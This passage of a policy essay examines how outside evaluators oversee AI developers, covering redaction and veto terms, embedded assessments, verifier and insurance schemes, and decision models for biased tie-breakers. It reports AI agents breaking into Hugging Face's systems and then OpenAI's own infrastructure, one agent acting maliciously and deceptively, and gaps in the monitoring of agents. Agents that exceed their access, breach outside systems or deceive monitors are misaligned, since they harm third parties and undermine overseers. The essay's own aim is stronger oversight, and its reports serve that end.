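But the test could have missed a small exaggeration. Epoch AI's results had standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer would have had to overstate a score by roughly four to six points to stand out. Six of the seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch AI found, and the average gap across all seven was 1.1 points. That gap could easily be due to chance, though it could also reflect slight inflation.

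These results are good evidence against gross exaggeration on tests of this kind, but weaker evidence about safety findings. Anyone who can use a released model can repeat GPQA Diamond, so a developer that invented a score would risk exposure. There is no answer key for checking a judgement that a model falls short of replacing an expert. The incentive to exaggerate also reverses, because a company wants its model to look good at science but not at making weapons.

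Epoch AI's independence also limits its access. It can test what the public can use, but it would need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or the systems that monitor AI agents inside a company.

### Anthropic's veto over METR's review

METR's history shows how much the terms of that permission can vary. In its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, METR signed nondisclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that people should not consider its work on either model an audit.

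By 2026 METR could publish criticism, including its objections to the staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6. But it still reviewed that part of Anthropic's risk report, from March to May, under a nondisclosure agreement. METR had to submit its text to Anthropic before publication. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and METR could tell readers about any redactions. Anthropic could also veto the review altogether. It redacted nothing and let METR publish.

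Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish an unflattering review. But METR agreed with the company's conclusion, so we don't know whether Anthropic would have let an outsider publish the opposite one. An evaluator may also soften a draft to avoid a veto, and readers couldn't detect this from a published review with no redactions.

Anthropic agreed that METR could say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. This made it harder to veto the review quietly, because readers could have asked what had happened if it never appeared. METR treats the general veto as a feature of a pilot and wants developers to control only redactions in future reviews.

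METR agreed different terms for a report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It sent them a draft a week before publication without asking for their approval. But any of the four could withdraw partway through for any reason, and each could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. Companies removed several details that supported the main claims of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR did not mark each removal, and mentioned a redaction only where it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

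A right to withdraw can have much the same effect as a veto. A company that expects a bad finding can leave before anyone writes it down, and the companies that remain will tend to be those with less reason to fear a bad finding.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

An embedded assessment gives outsiders much deeper access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR carried out the first one at a leading AI developer in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents.

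The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. One had left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours of METR identifying it. METR called another "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider who had only read documents or used the model over the internet would probably have missed it.

The visit was also limited, in that one person examined a subset of the systems once, and a follow-up was only tentatively planned. METR's public account doesn't describe a formal procedure for escalating a serious problem if Anthropic declined to fix it. Anthropic acted quickly, so any lack of one did no visible harm.

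### Six days at OpenAI

METR's next embedded assessment followed the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

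OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the evaluators had seven questions to answer about what the agents did and why. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how OpenAI ran its investigation and planned to prevent a repeat.

Within those limits, OpenAI gave the evaluators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. But the evaluators could not question the unreleased model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

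The evaluators also had too little time to read everything, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the evaluators had mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. One analysing agent failed to make clear that another agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The evaluators had no specific evidence that it did this on purpose, but using a model from a different developer would have removed one reason for doubt.

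OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. In their first private report, the evaluators raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and the company invited them back. In their second, they noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts and arranged another visit. Evaluators have some bargaining power when they can tell readers what they were unable to see, and OpenAI had promised at the outset that these evaluators could describe the general scope and terms of their work.

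Beyond that description, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private report had contained over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, so the evaluators paraphrased some of the others. They state at the beginning that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

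### How the relationship affected the report

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the company's models, which METR valued at roughly $400,000. This is probably a minor stake, because METR spent the credits on the investigation and had raised commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months. METR could have paid for the computing, but only OpenAI could provide its transcripts.

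Access influenced how the evaluators wrote. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies. They also knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. Both considerations affected their "judgment calls" while they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions, though they stand by their substantive claims. OpenAI's comments led them to correct errors and to change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

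People seldom record where their stake in a decision influenced them, so this footnote is some of the best evidence available about outside evaluators. Their motive was partly public-spirited, because society loses if companies stop letting investigators in. But softening a sentence for that reason produces the same text as softening it merely to be invited back. Readers can't tell how much these worries changed the text, because nobody published the version the evaluators would have written without them.

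One LessWrong commenter argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse access after the next incident. Others objected to the small team and narrow scope, while another reader thought the report was much better than having only OpenAI's version. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the outsiders' analysis is 91 pages long and that OpenAI's own, released the same day, is 37. The longer document gives the public a good deal of evidence about the agents, but it can't settle whether OpenAI handled the incident well, because that question was out of scope.

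These relationships are also lasting longer. Between March and early November 2026, METR published six assessments of Anthropic's models, risk reports or internal systems, including reviews of two sections of the company's August risk report. In October it reported on a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee again found new weaknesses. Repeated work makes the evaluators better at finding problems, but it gives them more to lose if a company ends the arrangement.

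### Who controls the published text

Evaluators have begun to agree on the terms they should insist on. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, released a standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, at its public launch (Transluce, *AI Evaluator Forum*). The forum later wrote a separate letter on embedded evaluators. Drawing on that letter, Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should at least keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the developer, and refuse any reward that depends on the result.

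The investigation at OpenAI met the condition about rewards but not the one about editorial control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has committed to hosting a permanent team of outside reviewers and has proposed narrower limits on what it can publish. The company could redact information that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but it could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

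This improves on a general veto, but a company could argue that almost any embarrassing weakness is commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to state whether each report's redactions affect its conclusions. They would also give developers a limited time to correct factual errors and let them publish a response where the two sides still disagree.

They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer stop publication as long as the public learned that an assessment had taken place, when, and why. More developers might take part on those terms. But a developer that disliked the findings enough would then probably block publication, and they recommend guarantees that developers cannot do so.

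The timing of an assessment can bias its results. If developers decide when to invite evaluators, they may do so mainly when they expect good results. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes its members as using outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves that choice with the company. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous access, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Where that isn't yet possible, they suggest regular reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents. Unannounced visits, which inspectors of food, drugs and nuclear materials already make, would give a company less chance to prepare.

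### Rotation and cooling-off periods

An evaluator who sits in a developer's office for a year may come to like the people there and share their assumptions. Rotating evaluators between reviews limits this. But each newcomer has to learn the company's systems from the beginning, and METR's discoveries at Anthropic depended on that kind of knowledge. If the evaluator's organisation has too few people to rotate, Charnock and colleagues suggest that coworkers who do not work inside the developer check the findings periodically.

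An evaluator who expects to apply for a job with the developer soon has a reason to be lenient. A cooling-off period addresses this by making evaluators wait before they can take such a job. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised, and a similar rule covers senior auditors who want a senior financial post at a client.

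Developers have their own reason to want cooling-off periods, which keep evaluators from taking secrets to a rival. But a contract that only bars evaluators from joining competitors would leave the conflict of interest in place. It might even make the conflict worse, because the developer under review would be the only large AI company that could hire them right away. The rule has to cover jobs at the developer itself to protect the public.

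Disclosure is easier to apply. Before accepting a client, and every year afterwards, American audit firms must describe in writing any relationship that might reasonably bear on their independence. AI evaluators could do the same for shares, past jobs and close friendships. Charnock and colleagues think disclosure is especially important because so few people have the right expertise that banning everyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical.

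### Where a serious finding goes

Even a fully independent evaluator can only report a danger, and somebody else has to act on it. Charnock and colleagues propose that findings go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. They propose that serious or unresolved concerns go next to the board or another oversight body. As these arrangements mature, they think evaluators should also be able to take the worst cases to a government body if everything else has failed.

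The first step is not enough. At Anthropic, for example, the officer and the chief executive decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, so an evaluator who disputed such a finding would be asking the officer to overturn their own decision. A board is further from the work, but its members also have duties to the company. A government agency has the weakest stake in the product and may have legal powers to investigate. However, this step is the hardest to secure while assessments remain voluntary, because a company can refuse to host an evaluator who might report it to the agency.

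The agreement also needs to protect the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. They also recommend preserving the evaluators' rights as whistleblowers, so that a confidentiality clause could not stop them from warning the authorities about a grave danger.

### What outside scrutiny costs

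Developers have to vet evaluators, lend them computers, supervise access to the most sensitive systems and take engineers away from other work to answer questions. They also take a legal risk, because courts can order the release of documents that a company has shared with outsiders. A developer that invites scrutiny may expose faults that its less open competitors can keep hidden.

It is also reasonable for developers to fear leaks. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Working on-site lowers this risk because evaluators can use the developer's machines and leave the data in the building. But it also lets the developer watch the evaluators more closely, which may discourage employees from talking to them candidly.

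The shortage of evaluators may be harder to solve than the shortage of money. Charnock and colleagues point out that few organisations are qualified for embedded work, and that those that take it on may have to move people away from pre-release testing. One advantage of a small pool is that a developer who dislikes METR cannot easily find an equally respected replacement. But it also makes rotation difficult and leaves the same few people judging every leading company while depending on all of them for access.

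Other industries partly solve this problem with inspectors the company cannot send away. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at each power plant, and federal bank examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The law gives these inspectors access, so they don't have to worry about losing it over a harsh report, though they may still grow too friendly with the people they watch.

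### Verifiers whom the developer chooses and pays

Several American lawmakers want to write outside checks into law without having government staff carry them out. Under the leading proposals, the state would set safety goals and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to certify that developers meet them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and to a version by the policy writer Dean Ball, which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation.

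Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition between them should produce better, more current standards. But Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* acknowledges that how much access an evaluator gets can shape its entire method.

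The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme in spring 2026 that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

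California's SB 813 would have protected developers from lawsuits over harm if they met the standards of an accredited private body, but it failed in the 2026 session. Virginia told a state commission to study this approach. Under Illinois' simpler SB 315, large developers must hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the bill's safety requirements, as Charnock and colleagues note. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to help determine how independent and how qualified outside evaluators should be.

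AI Frontiers objects that under the American verifier schemes, developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Competition could then work against safety, because a strict verifier may lose business to a lenient one. A licence limits this leniency only if the government checks the verifier's work and is prepared to withdraw the licence.

These laws and METR's voluntary arrangements have nearly opposite weaknesses. METR takes no fee but can evaluate a company only when invited. Under these laws, a company would have to hire a verifier but could choose a different one the next year. The verifier would be making official findings about the company that paid it, as Boeing employees did when they certified aircraft for the regulator.

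A government could assign a verifier from the licensed pool and bill the developer, which would then pay for the verifier without choosing it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, so that no single developer pays for its own verdict. But the Frontier Model Forum would start the fund, so the industry as a whole would still have to stay out of decisions about who receives the money. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a body with government-approved standards that could discipline auditors.

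### Mandatory insurance as an alternative

AI Frontiers proposes replacing the developer-paid certificate with mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a danger may have to pay for the resulting harm out of its own capital, so it has a reason to examine a developer carefully, charge more for risky practices and refuse to cover the worst. The insurer's large stake in the outcome rewards it for judging the risk accurately, unlike a verifier's fee, which may reward the verifier for pleasing the developer.

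This should work best for harms that are fairly common and that courts can price. It is weaker for catastrophes, because an insurer can lose no more than the policy limit. Suppose a failure would cause $100 billion of harm, the policy covers $1 billion, and a $10 million safeguard would cut the yearly chance of failure from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The safeguard would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year, far more than it costs. But it would save the insurer only $1 million a year, too little to justify insisting on it.

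Insurers also compete for customers, and one that has never seen a catastrophic claim may set its price too low for years. Others may not want to cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle requests from insurers to exclude AI risks from their policies. If exclusions became common, a legal requirement to carry insurance would need either a government backstop or a limit on what the policy must cover. A low limit would leave out the disasters that safety evaluations are mainly meant to prevent.

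## What the cases share, and when a rule beats discretion

In each of the seven cases, somebody or something with a possible stake could settle a question on which other people or tests disagreed. The table compares how that decision was set up in each case. For Boeing it covers the rudder cable decision, and for OpenAI the GPT-4o update.

| Case | Who decides | Stake | Who establishes the split | If nobody acts | Is the split public? | Who can reverse the decision |
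|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate | The Vice President, freely | Party and career | Anyone, by counting votes | The motion fails | Yes, with names | Congress, though a judge normally serves for life |
| Speakers | The Speaker, by convention | Party, except in Britain | Anyone, by counting votes | In Britain, the Speaker must vote | Yes | The House, in a later vote |
| Boeing | An FAA manager | No Boeing salary; other motives unclear | FAA managers, who received the objections | No certificate | Only after Congress investigated | The FAA, which can ground aircraft |
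| OpenAI | An unnamed person at the company | Sales and users' approval | OpenAI | The launch went ahead | Afterwards, without numbers | OpenAI, which withdrew the update |
| Anthropic's survey | The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive | Jobs and the company's success | Anthropic, after contacting five people | Anthropic owed a sabotage report either way | Yes, including the first answers | Anthropic |
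| AI judges | A third model | Likeness to the model under review | Software that compares verdicts | Whatever the developer programmed | Only if the developer publishes it | The developer's staff |
| Outside evaluators | The developer, after the evaluator reports | Evaluators want future access and sometimes fees | The evaluator | The developer's own finding stands | Subject to redaction or veto | The developer, or a regulator with the power |

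Having a stake explains less about how people decide than one might expect. FAA managers drew no pay from Boeing and still sided with it, while a committee chair in British Columbia voted down an amendment from a government minister. The cases differ most clearly in who establishes that there is a split. Anyone can count the votes in a legislature, but an AI developer usually decides for itself whether its evidence is divided.

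### What a laboratory lacks

The Senate has protections that a laboratory doesn't. The fact that the Vice President openly takes sides and still breaks ties alone therefore doesn't by itself justify a manager's discretion at an AI developer.

The Vice President can vote only when a public count is tied, whereas a manager can call the evidence balanced without counting anything. Anthropic's survey resembled a count, but the company changed the total after private conversations.

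Opposition in the Senate is also public. When Vance broke the tie on the budget bill, 50 senators had just voted against it on the record, and they could openly explain why. At an AI developer, employees who doubt a model may not know how many colleagues agree, and confidentiality may keep them quiet. Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team is paid to find fault, but it could not block the decision on Opus 4.6.

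Finally, voters can remove a Vice President, though they seldom do so over a tie-breaking vote. The people an unsafe model might harm have no vote on who runs the company that develops it. Customers can leave, but they may be happy with a model that helps someone else build a weapon. Shareholders can replace directors, but they usually profit from a release.

### What a biased tie-breaker costs

We can compare discretion with a rule using a simple model. Suppose reviewers have split over 1,000 AI systems, of which 200 are unsafe. Releasing an unsafe system does 10 units of harm, and delaying a safe one does 1. These numbers are illustrative.

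Always holding disputed systems would needlessly delay 800 safe ones, for a total loss of 800, or 0.8 per system. Releasing every disputed system would let out 200 unsafe ones, for a loss of 2 per system.

A tie-breaker who examines each system and judges it correctly 90 per cent of the time would see a warning for 180 of the unsafe systems and a false warning for 80 of the safe ones. If they hold every system with a warning, they release 20 unsafe systems, for a loss of 200, and delay 80 safe ones, for a loss of 80. The average loss is 0.28 per system, about a third of the loss under the rule.

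A tie-breaker with a stake may ignore some warnings, perhaps by sincerely deciding that the test was flawed. Ignoring all 260 would release 180 more unsafe systems, which adds 1,800, and avoid 80 needless delays, which saves 80. The net increase is 1,720, or 1.72 per system. If the tie-breaker ignores a share *s* of warnings at random, the average cost is therefore

0.28 + 1.72*s*.

This equals the rule's 0.8 when *s* is 0.52/1.72, or about 0.30. Discretion is therefore better than the rule only if the tie-breaker ignores fewer than about three warnings in ten.

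Tie-breakers who ignore warnings may not learn from experience to stop. Of the 260 warnings, 80 are false, so a tie-breaker who ignores one is right 31 per cent of the time. An unsafe system may also do no visible harm for months, which can make ignoring warnings look safer than it is.

To vary the assumptions, let *p* be the chance that a system is unsafe, *a* the tie-breaker's accuracy, and *R* the cost of a wrong release, measured in needless delays. The share of ignored warnings at which the rule and discretion cost the same is

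*s* = [(1 − *p*)*a* − *p*(1 − *a*)*R*] / [*paR* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)].

The next table gives this share when *p* is 0.2.

| Tie-breaker's accuracy | *R* = 5 | *R* = 10 | *R* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.57 | Rule always cheaper | Rule always cheaper |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.17 | Rule always cheaper |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

Expertise improves discretion, but doesn't always make it better than the rule. With *R* at 10, even a tie-breaker whose judgement is never wrong does worse than the rule if they ignore more than 40 per cent of warnings. If a wrong release does more than 36 times as much harm as a needless delay, an honest tie-breaker who is right 90 per cent of the time also does worse than the rule.

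The result also depends on what share of disputed systems are unsafe. With *R* at 10, releasing them all does less harm than holding them all if fewer than one in 11 is unsafe. A rule that applies whenever a single reviewer objects might mostly catch systems with a risk this low and do more harm than good.

Nobody has measured *s* for the tie-breakers in these cases. Boeing's survey measured perceived pressure, not whether findings changed, and the Anthropic employees who changed their answers may have been correcting a mistake. A developer could estimate *s* by showing the same warnings to the usual tie-breaker and to reviewers who don't know which company's model the warnings concern, then comparing how often each dismisses them.

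### Why unwelcome advice is more informative

In this model, a tie-breaker who favours release holds a system back only after a warning. When the tie-breaker does hold one back, the chance that it is unsafe is therefore 69 per cent, up from 20 per cent before the decision, however many other warnings the tie-breaker ignores.

A decision to release becomes less informative as the tie-breaker's bias grows. If the tie-breaker is honest, 2.7 per cent of the systems they release are unsafe. If they ignore 30 per cent of warnings, 9 per cent are unsafe. If they ignore more than 30 per cent, it is better to hold a system even when they decide to release it.

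The political scientist Randall Calvert made biased advice a subject of formal study in a 1985 *Journal of Politics* article, which argued that a rational decision-maker may have reason to seek it. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's model to foreign policy and argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation cannot.

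*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) builds on Calvert's work with a model that makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose a project's value is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10. A neutral adviser recommends it if the value is above 0, so their "no" implies an average value of −5 and their "yes" an average of 5. An adviser who gains an extra 6 from the project recommends it if the value is above −6, so their "no" implies a much lower average of −8, but their "yes" implies an average of only 2.

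A sceptical parliament that wants an expected value of at least 3 would accept the project if the neutral adviser recommended it, but not if the keen one did. Letterie and Swank conclude that a policy-maker who must persuade parliament has a reason to choose an adviser closer to parliament's view. Similarly, a developer that wants the public to trust its releases should choose evaluators who are more sceptical than its managers.

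None of this makes bias desirable in general. In the same model, a policy-maker who only wants information does best with an adviser who shares their leaning, because that adviser says "yes" exactly when the policy-maker would.

Outside evaluators can also give unwelcome advice. METR depends on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's work. Yet in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Its disagreement about the threshold deserves more weight than its agreement about the risk, because only the disagreement could have harmed METR.

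### How much freedom to give a biased expert

Economists study this problem as delegation. A principal, such as the owner of a firm, has the authority to decide, while an agent has better information but different aims. In Bengt Holmström's 1977 framework, the principal commits to a set of permitted decisions and lets the agent choose among them.

*Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) uses a standard version of the problem, in which a number θ between 0 and 1 represents the facts. The owner wants an investment of size θ, while a manager who likes large projects wants θ + *b*, where *b* is the manager's bias. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the actual investment and the size they prefer. When the bias is small, the owner usually does best to approve proposals up to a certain size and decide larger ones personally. By analogy, a developer could let its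 staff settle disputes over minor updates but not over new frontier models.

Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show more generally that a single continuous range of permitted choices is best if the two sides' aims are close enough. If their aims are too far apart, discretion may be worthless. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) gives a uniform example in which the principal should permit only one decision once the bias reaches ½.

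Linking two decisions can make some discretion worthwhile again. For instance, a developer could require a manager with two disputed models to hold one back. A general wish to release models wouldn't favor either one, so the manager would have more reason to choose based on what they know.

These results usually assume that the principal knows how likely each state of affairs is, which is doubtful for a new kind of AI. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and looks for the rule with the smallest possible loss in the worst case. Among fixed rules, it finds no useful compromise between giving the agent full freedom, which is best if *b* is at most ½, and giving it none, which is best if *b* is larger.

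When *b* is ½, the best fixed rule has a worst-case loss of ¼. The principal can reduce this to 3/16 by choosing at random between a rule and discretion, fixing the decision at ¼ with probability ⅓ and otherwise letting the agent choose anything from ½ to 1. This helps because the fixed decision does badly when θ is high, while the agent's choice does badly when θ is low.

The best random rule always permits a low default decision, forbids everything slightly above it, and sometimes permits a range of much higher decisions. An agent who wants to go a little above the default has to either stay there or take a large step, and stays unless the facts are good enough to make the large step attractive.

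A developer could similarly keep a disputed AI model in limited testing, forbid small extensions, and allow a full release only after the AI model had cleared a demanding hurdle. This would prevent the company from drifting towards release through small steps. But in the theoretical model, a fixed hurdle doesn't reduce the worst-case loss unless the hurdle also varies at random. To add that randomness, the developer could draw lots to decide which disputed releases need outside approval.

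All this assumes that the agent cares somewhat about the facts. Some managers might want to release a model whatever the tests found. For such agents, *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) finds that offering a continuous range of choices reveals none of their information. The best arrangement lets the agent make a proposal and the principal accept or refuse it.

The theory also assumes that the principal keeps to the rule. Alonso and Matouschek borrow the phrase "loaned, not owned" for delegated authority, because an owner can overrule a manager afterwards. A developer can also take back its promises. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it wants and concludes that the policy ultimately depends on trust. In the economists' models, the person who bears the loss sets the limits, but an AI company usually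 sets its own limits while the public bears much of the risk. Unlike a company policy, a law can correct that mismatch.

### Defaults and further tests

The seven cases show where each of the constraints available to developers is weak. A default works best when the tie-breaker can't set it aside alone. The default for Boeing's rudder cable was cautious, but FAA managers could set it aside over their specialists' objections. Anthropic's promise of a sabotage report was firmer because it applied whatever the survey found. A developer should therefore decide the default and the conditions for leaving it before any results arrive, and one condition should be that somebody outside the company agrees.

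More testing can be better than either a permanent hold or an immediate decision. Suppose a short delay for tests adds a loss of 0.1 per system, and unbiased reviewers then judge each system with 90 per cent accuracy. The total loss is 0.38, less than half the loss from always holding. It is also lower than the loss from an equally accurate insider who ignores more than about 6 per cent of warnings.

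The developer has to decide in advance how many tests to run. If an unsafe model has a 10 per cent chance of passing any one test, a developer that runs up to three independent tests and stops at the first pass has a 27 per cent chance of releasing it.

Further investigation also achieves little if managers can overrule the result, as they did after the FAA's safety review of the rudder cable.

### Counts, follow-up and written reasons

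A developer gives up little by publishing the original split, because the number of people on each side reveals almost nothing about how a model works. Outsiders could challenge Anthropic's count of zero only because its system card also gave the first answers.

To judge which side was right, readers need the evidence as well as the count, and companies guard the evidence more closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

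A company that asks people to reconsider should ask both sides, because asking only one will skew the count even if everyone is honest. Speaker Neil Andrew asked both sides in 2000 when he put a tied question to the whole Australian House again. By contrast, FAA managers reached agreements with Boeing without consulting their own oversight staff. Showing AI judges each pair of answers in both orders serves a similar purpose to asking both sides.

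Written reasons help if they answer the objection. Denison's explanations gave later Speakers a principle to follow, and Chouhan's were clear enough that readers could find their weakness. The FAA manager's reply about the rudder cable addressed procedure but not safety. Requiring reasons is a weak constraint by itself, because an intelligent tie-breaker can find a respectable reason for either answer. It would be stronger if the dissenters could publish a reply alongside the decision.

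### Recusal and the power to stop

Recusal works only if somebody with less of a stake can take over. The Chief Justice can preside at a President's trial, but an employee of a developer can't remove the conflict of interest by handing a decision to a colleague. A developer can replace its AI judge with another company's model, though the two may make the same mistakes.

The obvious replacements are outsiders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic also said that independent evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. That is a good standard, but METR may find it hard to be operationally independent, since it can't do this work without access that Anthropic controls.

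Some reviews still ran under older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes began *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR before the announcement. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but said the agreements OpenAI signed in November fall short of that promise.

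Disclosing a stake is easier than removing it, but disclosure alone may not achieve much. *Biased advice* (Robertson, 2011) reviews evidence on how laypeople use advice and concludes that mandatory disclosure helps when an unbiased adviser is also available. Having such an adviser affected people's performance more than anything else.

A developer could also give insiders the power to stop a release but not to approve one. The Vice President has almost the reverse power, since only a vote in favour changes the result.

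Suppose, in the model, that a disputed release needs the approval of an unbiased outsider with 80 per cent accuracy, that an insider with 90 per cent accuracy can only block it, and that their mistakes are independent. The outsider approves 40 of the 200 unsafe systems and an honest insider blocks 36 of those, so four are released, for a loss of 40. The outsider delays 160 of the 800 safe systems and the insider wrongly blocks 64 more, for a loss of 224. The average loss is 0.26 per system, slightly lower than when the honest insider decides alone.

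If the insider ignores every warning, the outsider's decisions stand and the loss rises to 0.56. With full discretion, this insider would release everything, for a loss of 2. An insider who stopped every release out of excessive caution or rivalry would bring the loss to 0.8, the same as under the rule. The advantage shrinks if both people tend to miss the same dangers, as they might if the developer chose what evidence the outsider saw.

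### The cost of holding and ways around the rule

Holding back a safe model can deprive patients of a treatment or leave a security flaw open, and a less careful company may release a similar model in the meantime. If the harm from a needless delay is set at 2.5 instead of 1, always holding does as much harm as always releasing. A tie-breaker with a stake who uses even some of the available information is then better than the rule. This is the strongest argument for discretion, and it applies most when the risk is modest and the product is useful.

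Holding a model back also doesn't remove all the danger, since the company's own staff may still use it. Suppose an unsafe model causes a loss of 2 even when the company holds it back. The loss from always holding then rises to 1.2, and discretion leads to a smaller loss as long as the tie-breaker ignores less than 41 per cent of warnings.

Restrictions can have other drawbacks when an expert has to work to learn the facts. In the model of *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), the principal never gains by narrowing the expert's options. Banning the option most likely to be right would make the expert investigate more, but the losses when that option was right would outweigh the benefit. An automatic hold could discourage investigation, because nobody would need to find out which side was correct. That is another reason to make the hold temporary and use it to run tests.

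People can also get around a rule. Suppose a manager calls the evidence clear in a fifth of disputed cases, so that the rule does not apply, and releases those systems. The rule's average loss rises from 0.8 to 1.04, and discretion has a lower loss until the tie-breaker ignores 44 per cent of warnings. But a manager willing to evade the rule so often might ignore at least as many warnings if there were no rule.

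Even a numerical threshold leaves room for interpretation. The threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy is AI progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In a filing before it sold shares to the public, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's published assessment that Anthropic has probably crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the redacted version. Both conclusions depend on judgements about how fast progress used to be and what is causing it now, and the company that has to act on the answer shouldn't be the only one making them.

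### What insiders know

Defenders of discretion can reply that outsiders know too little to take over, but in the model a fairly small bias cancels out the benefit of an insider's extra knowledge. An honest outsider with 80 per cent accuracy produces a loss of 0.56. An insider with 90 per cent accuracy does better only if they ignore fewer than about 16 per cent of warnings.

*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a model of a leader who can consult a well-informed but biased adviser, a less informed one with views closer to the leader's, or both. If the biases are small, the leader should consult both. As the well-informed adviser's bias grows, the leader should first rely on that adviser alone, and then switch to the less informed one if the bias becomes too large.

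Surprisingly, the middle stage means dropping the more loyal adviser. A biased adviser may tell the truth because a lie would push the decision further than even they want. If the leader also listens to someone else, each report moves the decision less, so a lie is less likely to push it too far. A developer that adds outside reviewers may therefore find its own experts less candid than before. If those experts recorded their views before seeing the outsiders' findings, they would still have a reason to lie, but others could compare the two.

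Part of the insiders' advantage comes from access that the developer could share with outsiders. METR's employee needed only three weeks inside Anthropic to find monitoring gaps that the company had missed.
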